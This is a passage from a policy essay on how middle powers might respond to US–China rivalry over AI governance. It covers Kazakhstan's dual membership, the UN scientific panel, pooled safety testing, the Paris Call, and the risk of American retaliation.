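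The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change. The draft is therefore evidence of what some American officials wanted, not of settled policy. China's embassy replied that politicising technology would stifle progress in AI. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese observers who call the approach coercive and warn that it could split supply chains.

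Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO treaty in Shanghai three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country cannot make the technology it wants, so it needs suppliers from both sides. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on Meta's published weights. It also plans a data centre complex with 100,000 AI chips.

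If Washington enforced the rule, Kazakhstan would find the chips very hard to replace, while it would lose little at first by leaving WAICO because the organisation is not yet running. But Kazakhstan also has critical minerals that the United States wants, which may be why it had been able to stay in both groups as of 22 October.

None of this has yet led to an identifiable loss of safety cooperation. Kenya, for instance, signed the WAICO treaty and works with the United States and Britain in the Network. The passages Reuters quoted from the draft did not apply the rule to the Network. If American officials extended the rule to cover it, Kenya might have to choose between joint guidance on testing and a Chinese offer of training and technology, and it is not clear that it would choose the guidance. The letter also seems at odds with the US government's agreement a month later to hold its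 own regular dialogue on AI with China.

### The United Nations as the place for everyone

The United Nations is the main alternative to the two camps because both belong to it. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Choosing the panel's members was more divisive. In February 2026 the assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 experts proposed by Secretary-General António Guterres. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

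In that vote, governments in Europe and Asia that depend on the United States for their defence voted the same way as China and Russia, not the United States, so the division between the two camps did not decide the result. The American vote fits a policy of opposing any global body for AI. That same month in New Delhi, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called for rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

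At the Global Dialogue's first session in July, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW. The two-day session was unlikely to settle that disagreement. Magliveras dismisses the UN effort because neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding law. But the panel still gives countries without a safety institute assessments they can use without having to ask Washington or Beijing.

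On 23 November 2026, Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Oversight will be the difficult part because the United States openly opposes it, and China, which has long favoured a central role for the UN, may praise the idea but be reluctant to let inspectors examine its companies' unreleased models.

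| | Members | Legal form | What it does about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Refers to "trustworthy systems" |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 signatories | Non-binding statement | Refers to "secure and trusted" AI |
| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Treaty, not in force when China ratified it | Lists addressing risks as one of four purposes |
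| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assembly resolution | Assesses evidence for all UN members |

### The case for a middle-power coalition

Middle powers could also respond to the rivalry by building cooperation among themselves that would survive a quarrel with a large power or between the two rivals. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026, during the dispute over Greenland, that middle powers had to act together or end up "on the menu". On AI, he wanted Canada to work with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

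The best evidence for this view is what happened to America's allies in 2026. The June directive on Anthropic's models and the September hold on British testing interrupted foreign access, even though most of the affected governments had no dispute with Washington about AI safety. An arrangement to share testers, computers and findings takes months to negotiate, so governments need one in place before the next interruption.

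Middle powers also have more strengths as a group than any one country has alone. Britain has the strongest testing institute outside the United States, and the European Union has legal powers over companies that sell there. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use.

Pooled testing is the easiest form of cooperation to start. Members could divide up the work on each new model, with one testing cyberattack skills and another testing safeguards in Asian languages, and then exchange results. The Network's exercise on AI agents worked roughly this way. A coalition could add what the Network lacks, such as a shared secure computer and an agreement on who may see sensitive findings.

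It could also spread the risk of losing access. Suppose each of n institutes has a probability p of keeping access to a new model during a dispute. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one keeps it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five institutes each have an independent 50% chance of access, the probability that at least one has it is about 97%, and that institute could tell the others what it found. But if one decision in Washington determines access for all five, the probability stays at 50% however many institutes join. The June directive was such a decision, so a coalition would not have preserved access to the two models. A coalition would help more when a company or government singles out one member, provided the terms of another member's access allowed it to share its findings.

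Joint bargaining is meant to address this weakness by giving others more to lose if they cut off the whole group. The coalition could offer developers one respected test in place of several national ones. It could also agree that members' public services would buy only models its testers had examined before release. An American company that wanted those customers would then have a reason to lobby its own government to give the coalition access.

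However, Britain's interests may differ from the group's. It recovered its access in October through its own minister's lobbying. If it bargained for everyone, the talks might take longer, and Washington might refuse the group what it would have given Britain alone. The other members would need to offer Britain something in return, such as money, specialised staff or leverage from European law. Otherwise, Britain has good reason to support the coalition in speeches but negotiate separately on important matters.

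### A go-between for Washington and Beijing

Some supporters also hope that a middle power could act as a trusted go-between for the United States and China. Small or neutral countries have done this before. Hungary helped get American instruments onto Soviet spacecraft, and Austria hosted the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. For AI, a go-between could host technical meetings while official talks are suspended, or keep a shared list of what counts as a serious incident.

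Singapore is a plausible candidate because its researchers have worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its institute has led exercises for the Network. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, is another. Kazakhstan belongs to both camps, but membership alone does not give it the technical reputation the role requires. Kenyan officials could take the simpler step of proposing that WAICO adopt parts of the Network's published guidance, which could be done without sharing secrets and with very little trust.

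The more ambitious versions face the same distrust that divides the United States and China. A neutral tester could in theory examine an American and a Chinese model and tell each government only whether the other's model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. But both governments would have to trust the tester's staff and computers with a valuable unreleased model, and neither is likely to do that soon.

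The United States and China have also reopened direct talks, so they may feel little need for a go-between at present. A go-between would be more useful as a fallback in case those talks stop. Maintaining that fallback takes little effort, but the draft letter shows how a large power could make it risky. If Washington treats contact with Chinese bodies as disloyalty, a country has to risk its standing with the United States to act as a go-between.

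### First steps in 2026

Britain has gone furthest in planning a coalition of middle powers. Reuters reported in 2026 that Britain intended to work with other middle powers on AI security, and in October it renewed its partnership with Canada. Canada was an easy first partner because the two countries already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. A similar agreement with Japan or Singapore would be a better sign that Britain is willing to share sensitive findings outside that alliance.

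On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

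The companies' signatures are the most valuable part of the Paris Call, since most of the models that need testing belong to American firms. But the words "where appropriate" let those firms decide when to submit to a test. Another order from Washington like the June directive might also prevent a willing company from keeping its promise. The alerts may last longer, because a company can describe an accident without handing over the model that caused it.

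### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that middle powers cannot steer frontier development and should prepare for its effects. He seems to be right about the pace of development. A few American and Chinese companies decide what to train next, under pressure from each other and their own governments. The summits brought dozens of middle powers together to discuss the dangers, but there is little sign that any developer trained a smaller model as a result.

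The argument is especially strong for small governments because their officials have limited time. If the best people at Canada's AI safety institute spend most of a year negotiating a statement on frontier limits that the US government ignores, they can't spend that time helping hospitals repair vulnerable software. That work is useful whether or not American and Chinese companies slow AI development.

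But governments need some idea of AI's effects to prepare for them, and pooled testing is one way to get it. A government that learns from testing what a new model can do to weakly defended networks has more time to protect them than one that learns from an attack months later. Leicht's advice is therefore compatible with much of what a coalition would do, and he and the coalition's supporters mainly disagree about how much effort to spend on influencing developers.

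Testers have occasionally influenced AI models in small ways. For example, British testing made GPT-5 safer without changing its release date or capabilities. A coalition of middle powers could reasonably hope for more safety improvements of this size, but it should not expect to set limits on training unless its members were willing to use their leverage over the chip supply.

### The risk of American retaliation

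Using the chip supply as leverage would be dangerous for the Netherlands and South Korea. Withholding chipmaking machines and memory chips until Washington restored their testers' access to American models might in theory slow American AI development. But the United States could respond with tariffs, restrict the American components in ASML's machines, or question its commitment to defend South Korea. It would be reckless to risk these responses for early access to a model that will probably go on public sale within months.

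Washington could draw the most exposed members out of the coalition one at a time by offering them an exemption from punishment if they left. Singapore needs American licences for advanced chips under the November rule, and the Baltic states rely on American troops. The draft letter applies the same method to countries that join China's organisation, by making them choose between two memberships.

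The risk of retaliation depends on what the coalition does. Testing publicly released models takes nothing from the United States, which benefits when foreign testers find flaws in American products. Sharing unreleased test results without permission could lead Washington to cut off the member that leaked them. Joint bargaining carries a risk between these two, and would probably provoke less hostility if the coalition invited the American institute to take part and published its terms.

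A coalition that avoids everything Washington dislikes will have little influence over Washington. It probably makes sense for members to begin with pooled testing and shared alerts, which are worth having even if relations with Washington stay good, and to attempt joint bargaining only once they are used to relying on one another.

### What would show that a coalition works

The next interruption in American access will be a much better test of the coalition than more signatures, which would prove very little. If Britain loses access again and Japanese or Canadian testers can legally tell it within days what a new model can do, the coalition will have provided something that no member had alone in 2026. It would also be a good sign if a developer gave access to the group as a whole, or if Britain declined a private exemption that excluded its partners.

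If American and Chinese specialists kept meeting in a third country after their governments had suspended direct talks, that would be strong evidence that middle powers can act as go-betweens. Meetings held while relations are good, as they are now, would be weaker evidence, because the two sides can already meet without help.

How members spend money is an earlier sign of whether they trust the coalition. Members that trusted it would pay for a shared computer or lend staff to one another for years at a time, and would stop duplicating some of the work at home. If every member keeps its own full set of tests and sends only diplomats to the joint meetings, none of them expects to be able to rely on the coalition when they need it.
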